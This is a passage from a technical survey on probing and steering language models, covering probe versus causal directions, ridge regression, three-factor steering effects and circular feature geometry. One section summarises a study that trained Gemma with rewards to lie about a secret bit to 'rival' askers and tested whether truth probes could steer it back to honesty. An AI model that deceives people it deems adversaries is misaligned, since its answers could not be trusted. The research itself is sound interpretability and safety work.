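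| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found practically no correlation between how accurately a linear probe predicted a property and how much removing that property hurt BERT's performance. The contrast was clearest between parts of speech and phrase boundaries. A probe could predict both well, but BERT's accuracy fell by 32 points when parts of speech were removed and did not fall when phrase boundaries were.

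Six properties are too few to say much about a correlation, and the damage also tends to increase with the number of directions removed. For grammatical relations, the procedure removed almost all of BERT's 768 dimensions, so removing random directions did nearly as much damage. Phrase boundaries mattered slightly when the word to predict was hidden, as it is during BERT's training. In that case, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with less than half a point for random directions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, in which case the last layer would still contain information that the model no longer uses.

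### How least squares puts weight on quiet directions

A probe can also find the wrong direction for a feature that the model does use at the same layer. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) traced one such failure to ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a probe for a numerical feature such as a birth year.

Suppose we have n activations, each with a target value fⱼ, and shift both so that their averages are zero. We can describe the activations by their principal components, which are perpendicular directions chosen so that the activations' coordinates along them are uncorrelated. Let zⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the coordinate of activation j along component i. The probe chooses the weights wᵢ that minimise

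Σⱼ (Σᵢ wᵢzⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ − fⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ²

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, with strength λ. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, and with λ > 0 it is ridge regression.

When we multiply out the square, the terms that mix two components vanish because their coordinates are uncorrelated. We can therefore solve for each weight separately. For a single component, setting the derivative to zero gives

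Σⱼ zⱼ(wzⱼ − fⱼ) + λw = 0

and therefore

w = Σⱼ zⱼfⱼ / (Σⱼ zⱼ² + λ) = cov / (variance + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the coordinate and the target, and the variance is that of the coordinate.

The trouble comes from the division by the variance. Take a component that has nothing to do with the target. Its true covariance is zero, but in a sample of n examples it will typically come out at around σ_v σ_f/√n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the target. Without a penalty, dividing by σ_v² gives a weight of around

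σ_f / (σ_v √n)

which grows without limit as σ_v shrinks. The quieter an irrelevant direction is, the more weight it gets.

For example, let n = 8,000 and let the target have a standard deviation of 1. A pure noise direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically has a covariance of about 0.00011 with the target, which gives it a weight near 1.1. Suppose the model uses another direction, which has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.3 with the target. Its covariance is 0.3 × 2 × 1 = 0.6, so its weight is 0.6/4 = 0.15. If these were the only two directions, the probe would point about 82 degrees away from the one the model uses.

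The probe's weight vector, which a researcher would take as the direction of the feature, points almost entirely along the noise direction, but this would be hard to detect from the probe's predictions. Each direction contributes its weight times its coordinate to the probe's output. This is typically 1.1 × 0.01 = 0.011 for the noise direction and 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 for the direction the model uses, so the output comes almost entirely from the used direction.

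Ridge regression fixes the problem in this example. With λ = 10,000, λ/n is 1.25. The noise direction's weight falls to about 0.00009, but the used direction's weight only falls to 0.6/5.25 ≈ 0.11. The probe therefore now points within a tenth of a degree of the used direction.

The formula is standard statistics, and least squares is known to be unstable along directions in which the data vary little. Statisticians usually worry about this instability because it can cause poor predictions on new data. Emneby and colleagues used it to explain why a probe that predicts well can have no causal effect.

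### Birth years and belief states

They tested this on Llama-2-7B with birth years. Heinzerling and Inui had already shown that steering works in this case, so if a probe's direction failed to steer the model, the cause would be the probe. The test used 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19", with people born between 1900 and 1999, and probes fitted to the activation at the last token of the name in layer 8.

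An interchange intervention tested each direction by copying only the coordinate along it from one person's activation into another's. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the decade that the model then predicted on average and the first person's real decade. Besides the two probes, the test included a direction from DAS, which was trained to minimise this loss.

The second test used a small transformer that Adam Shai and colleagues had trained in 2024 on sequences of three symbols. A hidden process with three states generates the symbols. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, a model has to keep track of how likely each state is, given the symbols so far. These three probabilities are called the belief state. Both the belief state and the correct prediction for any belief state can be calculated exactly, so Emneby and colleagues knew how the output should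 change when they changed the belief state.

| Model | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |
| Toy transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |

In both models, the least-squares probe predicted the birth year most accurately by a wide margin, but its direction had almost no causal effect. Its intervention loss on Llama was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Ridge regression predicted the year less accurately but roughly halved the loss. This brought it close to DAS, even though ridge is fitted without interventions and DAS is not trained to predict the birth year.

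A working linear direction for birth years therefore existed at the same layer where the least-squares probe failed to find one. This failure is evidence against the probe rather than the linear representation hypothesis. Similarly, if a study finds that a feature is readable but not steerable, and it tried steering only along the probe's direction, it has not ruled out that another direction would work.

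Emneby and colleagues also tested whether the least-squares direction contained anything useful. They took the 100 components with the largest weights on Llama and used DAS to search every combination of them for a direction that changes the output, but found none. They also measured each component's covariance with birth year on held-out examples, and 3,976 of the 4,096 components were within three standard errors of zero.

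The birth-year test is limited because a swap moves the activation only as far as two people naturally differ. The standard deviation was about 0.14 along the least-squares direction and about 2 along the ridge direction. The test therefore doesn't rule out an effect from a much larger push along the least-squares direction, but such a push would take the activation well outside its normal range.

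On Llama, testing on fresh data was enough to spot a bad probe without intervening on the model. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes on 80% of the examples and tested them on the rest, the loss of the least-squares probe rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. The least-squares probe's large increase is expected, since 4,096 weights fitted to 8,000 examples would explain about half the variance of even a random target.

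On the toy transformer, the least-squares probe had no causal effect, even though its error on unseen sequences was about a tenth of ridge's (0.00043 against 0.0049). Sampling noise can't be the explanation in the main toy experiment either, because that experiment covered every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. A single direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. That direction's small covariance with the belief state must be real, though Emneby and colleagues do not explain its origin. Least squares divides the covariance by the variance, so a tiny variance inflates a real covariance just as much as a chance one.

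The penalty λ therefore has to be chosen by testing interventions. As λ grew, the probe loss rose steadily, while the intervention loss first fell and then rose again. On Llama, the best ridge direction had a variance of 3.8 and largely ignored the top principal component, whose variance was about 6,700 times greater, so ridge does not simply select high-variance directions. The reverse-prediction test also calls for caution, because a direction can have a causal role while accounting for a tiny part of the variance.

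The evidence covers one language model and one feature, plus a toy model. Even the best directions left about half of the birth-year loss, perhaps partly because the model does not encode everyone's birth year. DAS is also an imperfect reference, because it can find directions that pass a causal test but are not part of the model's normal computation. But that would not easily explain why ridge, which never optimises for interventions, came so close to DAS.

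### Why the best probe is rarely the best steering vector

As λ becomes very large, the variance in the formula becomes negligible and each weight becomes proportional to the covariance. If the target is a class label, 0 or 1, the vector of covariances points along the difference-in-means direction. Increasing λ therefore moves ridge regression between the two most common choices, from the accurate but unstable probe to the usual steering vector.

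Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions between these ends for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used a close relative of ridge regression for classes,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. To compare steering fairly, they adjusted the strength of each push so that all directions disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

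The best probes had a moderate λ and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a random example with the feature scores higher than a random example without it. The difference in means had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.89. The best steering directions lay closer to the difference in means in all six combinations of model and feature, and in 59 of 60 combinations in repeat tests at other layers.

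How much this matters depends on the feature. For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference in means. For sentiment, it steered about equally well, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference in means. But that advantage disappeared in two of the three models when the same kind of text was used for reading and steering. So a probe with a sensible penalty still steers the model, though often more weakly than the difference in means.

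The mismatch would remain even with unlimited data, because a good probe has to cancel out everything else that varies. The "cat" probe (1, −1) from the earlier example subtracts whatever "happy" adds to the reading. The inverse of Σ does this in general, turning the probe away from directions in which the activations vary for other reasons and towards directions that help cancel that variation. Stefan Haufe and colleagues described the same problem for brain recordings in 2014. A decoder can give a large weight to a sensor that carries no signal, because that sensor's noise helps cancel noise in the other sensors.

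One remedy is to restrict probes to directions that have a large effect on the output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that these probes steered much better, while their median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

Even when a probe's direction affects the output, much of its weight can come from features that don't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B into thousands of features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and then by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

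They then removed some of these features while the model was answering. Removing features that were on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, removing the same number that were only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe's reading. The gap in changed answers was smaller on data not used for the ranking, where the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. Some gap is expected because the shared features were selected for their influence on the output.

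### A truth bit that reads perfectly and steers poorly

The most striking mismatch appears in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), which studies models that give false answers. Each prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a request for it from either an ally or a rival. The model should tell the ally the truth and the rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it gave a false answer to every rival.

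A truth probe fitted only on ally prompts scored an AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts at the final layer, far below the 0.5 of random guessing. The true bit and the required answer are always the same with an ally and always opposite with a rival. Fitting on ally prompts alone therefore can't separate the two, and a probe that has learned the required answer will rank the rival prompts almost exactly backwards. When Jayabahu fitted a probe on both kinds of prompt, with the true bit as the label, it scored 1.000 on new rival prompts, so the earlier low score does not show that the training had hidden or erased the truth.

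The probe decoded the bit perfectly, although it may only be reading a copy of what the prompt states. To test whether the bit affected the answers, Jayabahu added the second probe's direction to the activations at layer 32 of 42. The model still gave a false answer to every rival when the added vectors were up to 8.6% of the typical length of an activation.

Larger pushes had mixed results:

- On the same model, pushes of up to 1.35 times the typical activation length made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.
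- On a Gemma model that had only received instructions to deceive rivals, the share of truthful answers when the bit was 1 moved between 37% and 52%, from 42% without steering. When the bit was 0, every answer stayed false.
- On a reward-trained Qwen2.5 14B, this share rose from zero to 57%, but only with a push of 2.18 times the typical activation length.
- At layer 24 of the instructed Gemma model, pushes of about 0.92 times the typical length or more controlled the answer completely. A push one way made the model always answer 1, and a push the other way made it always answer 0.

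In the last result, the intervention controls the model's answer rather than its honesty, since a model that always answers 1 is truthful only when the bit is 1. Adding a vector about as long as the activation may also overwrite the information the activation held.

The direction from the ally-only probe, which was useless for reading the truth on rival prompts, steered the model better. On the instructed model at layer 32, steering with it moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93% when the bit was 1. The two directions were nearly identical in early layers and had similar effects there. By layer 32 they were about 53 degrees apart on this model. At layer 40 they were further apart, but neither had much effect.

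This case is harder to interpret than the birth-year one, where ridge regression and DAS found a working direction for the same feature that the least-squares probe had read. The direction that works here may belong to another feature, the answer that the model is about to give. By layer 32, the model may already have used the bit to work out its answer, much as Elazar and colleagues suspected with phrase boundaries in BERT.

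Removing the bit could have helped to settle this, but Jayabahu's attempt failed. Projecting out the probe's direction did not change the reward-trained model's behaviour, but a new probe could still read the bit perfectly. Removing up to eight directions still left it partly readable, so the unchanged behaviour is no evidence that the model ignores the bit. Replacing the entire activation with one from another prompt did flip the answers, so something at this position controls them. But an activation also contains the speaker's role and the planned answer, so this result does not show whether the bit caused the flip.

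## Why does the same direction change the output in one context and not in another?

Unlike inert directions, which have almost no effect in any context, many directions affect a model's output by an amount that depends on the text, the token position and the strength of the push. These directions fail the condition for a linear causal effect, which requires the same push to have the same effect from every starting activation.

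### Splitting an effect into three factors

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Or Shafran and Mor Geva work out what determines the effect of a small push. Let sᵢ be the model's score, or logit, for token i as the next token, and let pᵢ be the token's probability:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

To measure a concept, researchers can choose a set of tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let rᵢ be 1 for these tokens and 0 for all others, and let pᵢ be the probability that the next token is token i. The probability that the next token expresses the concept is then P = Σᵢ rᵢpᵢ.

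Now add a small vector v to the activation h. Let J_h be the matrix of derivatives of all the scores with respect to the coordinates of h. To first order, the scores change by the vector a = J_h v, and differentiating the formula for pᵢ gives

Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ(aᵢ − ā), where ā = Σⱼ pⱼaⱼ

A token therefore becomes more likely only if its score rises by more than the average ā. Summing over the concept's tokens gives

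ΔP ≈ Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ(aᵢ − ā) = Cov_p(r, a)

This is the covariance of r and a over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. A covariance equals the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

ΔP ≈ σ_p(J_h v) · σ_p(r) · Corr_p(r, J_h v)

The first factor, capacity, is how unevenly the push changes the scores of the likely tokens. If it raises every score equally, the probabilities stay the same and the capacity is zero. The second factor, responsiveness, equals √(P(1−P)), where P is the concept's probability. It is largest when P is one half and close to zero when the concept is almost impossible or almost certain. The third factor, alignment, is positive if the push favours the concept's tokens over the others and negative if it does the reverse.

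In a model with only two possible outputs, the effect of the push depends strongly on the starting probability. If the push raises the log-odds of the first output by a small amount Δ, that output's probability p rises by about p(1−p)Δ. This is 0.25Δ at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01Δ at p = 0.01, so the same push has about 25 times the effect in the first context. Capacity here is Δ√(p(1−p)) and responsiveness is √(p(1−p)), so the two factors are not independent, and a low probability reduces both.

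A causal effect can be linear even when responsiveness is low. Dividing ΔP by P(1−P) gives the change in the concept's log-odds, which equals the average score change of the concept's tokens minus that of all other tokens. In the two-output example, this change is Δ at every p. But J_h can also differ between contexts. If all the later layers were linear, J_h would be the same at every activation, so any variation in it comes from non-linear steps between the intervention and the output.

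### How much the factors vary in real text

Shafran and Geva measured the factors at five depths in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They used 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations. For each concept, GPT-4.1 mini wrote two completions for each of 304 sentence openings, one that expressed the concept and one that was neutral. The concept's tokens were those that appeared only in the texts that expressed it.

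The squared capacity of v is vᵀG_h v, where

G_h = J_hᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J_h

The eigenvalues λᵢ of G_h give the model's sensitivity along a set of perpendicular directions. To count how many directions share most of this sensitivity, Shafran and Geva computed the effective dimension (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which equals k if k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Its median ranged from 23.3 for Qwen to 47.2 for Llama, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. It rose from 8–13 in early layers to 37–97 in late layers.

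The model is much more sensitive to some directions than to others, but the others still affect its output. The average difference-in-means direction, which is chosen for a concept, had only 90% more capacity than a random direction, so a random direction still had more than half as much. Their conclusion that only this small subspace affects the output is therefore too strong.

Responsiveness was studied by measuring which tokens gained probability under steering. As long as the text stayed fairly fluent, about 94.5% of the gains went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. Random directions showed the same pattern, which suggests that the context imposes this limit. The limit is loose, though, because 2.5% of Gemma's vocabulary is still about 6,400 tokens.

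To measure alignment, they calculated the direction that would promote a given concept most efficiently in each context. In most models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. One context's best direction, applied in another, achieved less than 10% of the best possible alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones.

Alignment can vary within a single prompt. For the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", Shafran and Geva calculated how adding a "green" direction at different positions would change the probability that the model answers "green". The model was most sensitive at the last position, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green", seven tokens earlier. The calculated effect was 3.2 times larger at "green" than at the last position.

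In their main test, Shafran and Geva steered along difference-in-means directions on 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top quarter of each factor with cases in the bottom quarter. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. With low alignment, steering towards a concept could make it less likely.

The formula implies that an effect is small when one factor is small, and that it changes sign when the alignment does. The experiment shows that this first-order formula works for pushes of a realistic size, and that the factors vary enough in ordinary text to change the effect substantially. Much of the 95% reduction probably comes from converting scores into probabilities, so the effect on log-odds may have varied less.

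The formula can also be used to choose where to steer. While a model was writing, Shafran and Geva used it to calculate the effect of steering at each earlier position and steered only at the best quarter. Steering scores, which combine how clearly the text expresses the concept with how fluent it is, were 44% higher on average than when they chose positions at random. Choosing the worst quarter lowered the scores by 15.5%. The effect of steering in a given context is therefore at least partly predictable, although the calculation requires derivatives of the model at every step.

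### Probes restricted to sensitive directions

The same measurements help repair probes that steer badly. For each concept and layer, Shafran and Geva averaged G_h over their examples and kept the 128 directions with the largest eigenvalues. They then trained what they call a causal probe, a linear probe that could use only these directions.

Steering with causal probes scored better than steering with ordinary probes in all four models, with median improvements of 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. Accuracy fell only slightly. Most of the gain came from clearer expression of the concept rather than more fluent text.

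The causal probes often only matched the difference-in-means direction, which needs no derivatives. They are therefore more useful for explaining why ordinary probes steer badly than for improving on the best simple method. Each causal probe also has a fixed direction, so it can avoid directions that rarely affect the output but can't adapt to a context where its own direction is badly aligned.

### How the effect depends on the dose

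The three-factor formula covers small pushes. Larger ones can have surprising effects even if the output layer reads the activation linearly, as Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove for a simplified model. In that model, steering with strength α changes the score of token i by αmᵢ, where mᵢ is the same in every context. The probability of the token then changes at the rate

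dpᵢ/dα = pᵢ(mᵢ − m̄), where m̄ = Σⱼ pⱼmⱼ

As α grows, probability moves to tokens with large mᵢ, so the average m̄ rises. A typical token gains probability until m̄ exceeds its own mᵢ, then loses it. Only the tokens with the largest mᵢ keep gaining.

For example, suppose three tokens have m = 0, 1 and 2, and in one context they start with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The second token's probability peaks at 32% when α ≈ 2.25, then declines. In another context, where the tokens start at 50%, 30% and 20%, it peaks at α ≈ 0.46. At α = 1, the second token's probability is therefore still rising in the first context but already falling in the second. In both contexts, the log-odds between any two of these tokens change in exact proportion to α, so a rise and fall in a token's probability is not evidence against a linear direction.

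Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that the total probability of the target concept keeps rising in their model, following an S-shaped curve. When they tested eleven language models, the probabilities of individual tokens peaked as predicted, and the concept usually became more common along an S-shaped curve. In the exceptions, the models began to produce punctuation at some steering strengths.

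Real transformers also have a limit that the simplified model lacks, because each layer rescales its input before using it. What the later layers add therefore stays bounded while the added vector αv keeps growing. At very large α, the final activation points almost exactly along v, so the push has the same effect in every context, but only because the scores no longer depend on the prompt. This may be what happened when Jayabahu's largest pushes made a model always give the same answer.

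### Predicting which features will steer

Calculating derivatives for every context is expensive, so several studies have looked for simpler signs that a direction will steer well. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compared how well the two classes separate with how well steering works. They used six models and 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best measure was a signal-to-noise ratio,

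SNR = ‖μ‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)

where μ is the difference in means, and tr Σ₊ and tr Σ₋ are the total variances of the activations with and without the feature. To measure steerability, they fitted a straight line to the average log-odds of the desired answer at different steering strengths, and took its slope. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model, and was still 0.74 across models after controlling for either the dataset or the layer.

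Part of this could come from the length of μ alone, since a longer μ both raises the ratio and makes each unit of steering larger. But the average cosine between μ and the individual differences, which does not depend on that length, predicted steerability almost as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82.

To find out why separation helps, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations as sums of known feature directions. The signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well μ recovered the true direction (rank correlation 0.91) and depended much less on how many other features were active. So poor separation may mean that the steering vector also contains other features. They caution that this evidence is correlational, so a third factor could drive both separation and steerability.

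Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used a measure that partly accounts for the later computation. The logit lens applies the model's final output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. Billa measured how often this gave the correct next token. Across 24 sets of prompts, each with two classes of answers, the best accuracy at any layer predicted the strongest steering effect with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Continent names had high accuracy and steered well, while odd versus even numbers had almost zero accuracy and barely steered.

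The prediction worked only when the sets of prompts had the same structure. For a more varied collection of tasks, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. The measure also gives higher scores to directions that already point at output tokens, and Billa judged steering by the probability of such a token.

Billa also found that steering was weaker in layers where random pushes changed the output more. This need not contradict the finding that steering needs high capacity, because capacity describes one chosen direction, while Billa averaged over random directions. A layer that reacts strongly to any push may also spread the effect over many unrelated tokens. Depth could also explain part of the correlation, since steering worked better in later layers.

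The effect of steering also depends on the kind of behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with prompting. Steering scored 90.8 for personality traits but only 51.4 for imitating public figures, while prompting scored 87.9 and 88.7. Low responsiveness is one possible explanation, because the facts and phrases that identify a particular person are probably very unlikely until a prompt mentions that person. The study did not test this, and a single vector may also contain too little information to describe a person.

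### The cylindrical account

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, by Gao, Zhang and colleagues, offers another explanation. It keeps the assumption that every concept has a fixed direction but allows the directions of independent concepts to overlap, as they do in superposition.

The activations of a text and a version of it that expresses the target concept differ by the sum of the contributions from all the concepts that changed. Gao and colleagues call the line along this difference the axis, and it is specific to the text. Each concept's contribution has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. Because the contributions add up to a vector along the axis, their perpendicular parts must cancel.

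A steering vector estimated from many texts will not lie exactly on the axis of a particular text. Gao and colleagues describe the deviation by its length and angle within a plane perpendicular to the axis, which makes their account cylindrical. At some angles the deviation mainly adds the target concept and helps steering, while at others it mainly adds competing concepts and delays or suppresses the target.

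They prove that the helpful angles can't be worked out from the axis and the steering vector alone. To see why, suppose three concepts in a plane have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A difference of (3, 4) could be three units of the first concept and four of the second, or five units of the third. The axis is the same even though different concepts changed.

The experiments used 100 concepts, mainly in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. When Gao and colleagues removed the part of the steering vector perpendicular to each text's axis, the target concept appeared only at higher doses, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. Texts with similar axes did not need similar doses; the correlation between axis similarity and dose similarity was −0.034.

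This supports the claim that a text's axis is a poor guide to the right dose. It does not show that the outcome is unpredictable in principle, because the proof covers only predictions made from two pieces of information. The model's derivatives contain more information, and Shafran and Geva used them to choose positions where steering worked better. The evidence for the cylinder is weaker. Gao and colleagues mapped it by taking the three main directions of variation among vectors they had optimised for a text, then calling the first the axis and the other two the plane. This procedure would give cylindrical coordinates for any set of vectors, but it would not automatically produce the regular pattern of good and bad angles that they found within the plane.

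Overlap also can't explain differences between contexts on its own. If the output depended linearly on the activation, the unwanted concepts in a steering vector would have the same side effects in every context. The log-odds can respond differently only if the later layers are non-linear or the concept's direction changes with the context. So with fixed directions, the cylindrical account still requires a non-linear step after the activation.

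### When adding works and removing does not

Some studies find that adding a direction can switch a behaviour on, but removing the same direction does not switch it off. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) looked for a direction that controls which language a model writes in. At each layer of Qwen 3.5 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, he took the principal component that best separated two languages. Pushing Qwen from English towards Chinese at layer 18 of 24 made 99% of the characters in its answers Chinese, compared with 3% for a random push of the same size.

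The effect of steering depended on the layer, the pair of languages and which of the two was the target. At layer 12, steering Qwen from English to Chinese was harder than steering it from Chinese to English. Steering from English to Spanish worked best at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21. The asymmetry between English and Chinese can arise even if steering changes log-odds linearly, because a model that assigns much higher probability to English needs a larger push towards Chinese before its output switches.

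Qwen's answers to Chinese prompts normally consisted of 89% Chinese characters. Removing the direction in early or middle layers left this share unchanged, but removing it in the last layer reduced it to 18%. Removal suppressed Spanish less completely. Srivastav concludes that the models store language redundantly, in more than one dimension.

That is plausible, but redundancy is compatible with a linear effect. If later layers add up two copies of a feature, a large push to one copy changes the total, while removing that copy leaves the other in place. The two interventions also moved activations by different distances, and a fair comparison would use equal ones. Removal set the component to its average over sentences in both languages, so it moved a typical Chinese activation only about halfway towards English. Many of the successful pushes in the middle and late layers were two or three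 times the full distance. In the last layer, where removal did work, a push of half the distance was also enough to turn 98% of the English model's output into Chinese.

*Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) reports a linear intervention that only partly works. The study used an existing transformer with 25.7 million parameters, trained to answer questions about cause and effect from data. In difficult cases, where correlation and causation suggest opposite answers, the model follows the correlation even though a probe can read the causal structure.

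Xun first replaced activations at the tokens that hold the evidence with activations from a counterpart that showed the desired behaviour. In the 48 qualifying cases, this produced 89% of the desired change on average. He then added a vector at the same layers and positions, and fitted a line to the model's predicted effects against the true ones. Perfect predictions would give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, and Xun had decided in advance that success required an intercept of at most 0.08.

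| Dose | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.382 | 0.824 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.677 |
| 1.0 | 0.264 | 0.572 |

The intercept improved with the dose but stayed far above the target, while the slope got worse. These results don't establish Xun's conclusion that no linear direction at this site can produce the desired behaviour. The two non-zero doses show that the second half of the dose improved the intercept less than the first half, but they don't show where the effect levels off.

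The comparison with the replacement is also uneven. Replacing an activation h with h′ is the same as adding h′ − h, so the successful intervention added a separate vector for each token. The failed intervention averaged these differences over the tokens and added the same vector at every position. The result may therefore show that the information differs between positions, rather than that it is non-linear.

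### Is the non-linearity in the representation or in the layers that read it?

The popular form of the linear representation hypothesis is about how models store features, so it still holds if a feature has the same direction in every context and only the later layers' response to it varies. If the direction changes with the context, no single vector represents the feature.

Most of the evidence above fits the first explanation. The curves in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* arise in a model whose output layer applies a linear map to the activation. The best directions that Shafran and Geva calculated depend only on the output probabilities and on how the later layers respond at a given activation. The variation in these directions between contexts therefore shows a change in how the model reads the activation, not in where it stores the concept.

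Joschka Braun favours the second explanation in his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. He found that steering Llama 2 7B was less reliable when the differences between individual positive and negative examples pointed in less consistent directions. He concludes that steering fails when a behaviour's representation is too non-linear for one vector to approximate. But in Bhattarai and Alhanai's artificial data, where every activation is a linear sum by construction, the differences can still disagree because other features vary between the examples. We would therefore expect inconsistent differences from either a non-linear representation or a linear one with noisy examples. Braun also found that seven styles of prompt produced vectors with distinct directions that steered about equally well. This is easier to explain if the vectors share a useful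 part and differ in their irrelevant parts.

Billa likewise interprets some failures as non-linear encoding. In Gemma 2 2B, a small neural network could recover answers from middle layers where the logit lens found none and steering had no effect. But the logit lens reads only along the directions of the output tokens, so it would also miss an answer stored along any other direction, even one that an ordinary linear probe could read.

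A cleaner test would take pairs of texts that differ only in the feature and check whether the difference in their activations is the same across contexts. If it is, but adding it to the activations has different effects in different contexts, the later layers are responsible. If the difference still varies after averaging out unrelated features, the model represents the feature differently depending on context.

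The answer affects which methods remain justified. If only the way later layers read the feature is non-linear, a probe or a sparse autoencoder can still measure the feature correctly, and steering could work with the same direction if its strength is adjusted to the context. Where later layers reverse the effect, the sign would have to change too. If the representation itself changes, adjusting the strength is not enough. For example, when a feature's values lie on a curve, the direction from one value to the next changes along the curve.

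## What happens when a feature's values lie on a curve and we steer in a straight line?

Suppose a feature has many values, such as the months of the year, and a model stores these values along a curve. Then no straight line passes through them in order. Steering in a single direction can therefore fail even if a linear probe can classify every value correctly and the output depends linearly on the activation.

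### Twelve months on a circle

Suppose a model stores the months at equal distances on a circle of radius 1, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0). Let u_m be the position of month m. Neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart, so the dot product of two different months is at most cos 30° ≈ 0.866, while the dot product of a month with itself is 1. A probe that computes h·u_April and applies any threshold between 0.866 and 1 therefore picks out April without error, and the same method works for every other month.

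Now let the model name a month. It gives month m the score 10(h·u_m), and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At April's own position, April scores 10, March and May score 8.66, and February and June score 5. April's probability is

1 / (1 + 2e^(−1.34) + 2e^(−5) + …) ≈ 0.65

and March and May get about 0.17 each.

To steer from January to July in a straight line, we add α(u_July − u_January) = α(−2, 0) to January's activation and raise α from 0 to 1. The activation moves along the horizontal axis and through the centre of the circle. April's score stays at 0 because its position is perpendicular to this axis. At the centre all months score 0, so each has a probability of 1/12, and everywhere else on the line April has less than that. The most likely answer is January on the first half of the line and July on the second half, so it skips the months in between. If we follow the upper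 half of the circle instead, the most likely answer passes through February to June, and each month has a probability of 0.65 when the activation reaches its position.

The scores here are a linear function of the activation, so the later layers do not cause the problem. Along the straight line, the log-odds of July against January rise linearly with α, from −20 to 20. The choice between these two months therefore has a linear causal effect, but the month as a quantity with twelve values does not, because no single vector moves every month to the next. The step from January to February is (−0.13, 0.5), and the step from July to August is the opposite, (0.13, −0.5). Adding the January step to July gives a point closest to June. The twelve steps average to zero because together they go once around the circle.

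How much worse a straight line is than the curve depends on the distance steered. Over a quarter of the circle, such as from January to April, the straight line is almost as good. Halfway along it, February and March get 43% each, compared with 46% each halfway along the arc.

### When is a feature more than a sum of directions?

One might try to describe the circle as two ordinary features, a horizontal one and a vertical one. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a definition that rules this out. They define a feature as a function that assigns a vector of one or more numbers to each input on which it is active. We may rotate and shift these vectors, then split their coordinates into two groups, a and b. The feature is reducible if some such split satisfies one of two conditions:

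- The feature is separable, which means that a and b are statistically independent: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture: p(a, b) = w p(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)p(a, b). In a share w of cases b is fixed at zero, and these cases do not overlap with the rest. Dog breeds might be an example, if each breed has its own direction and a text mentions one at a time.

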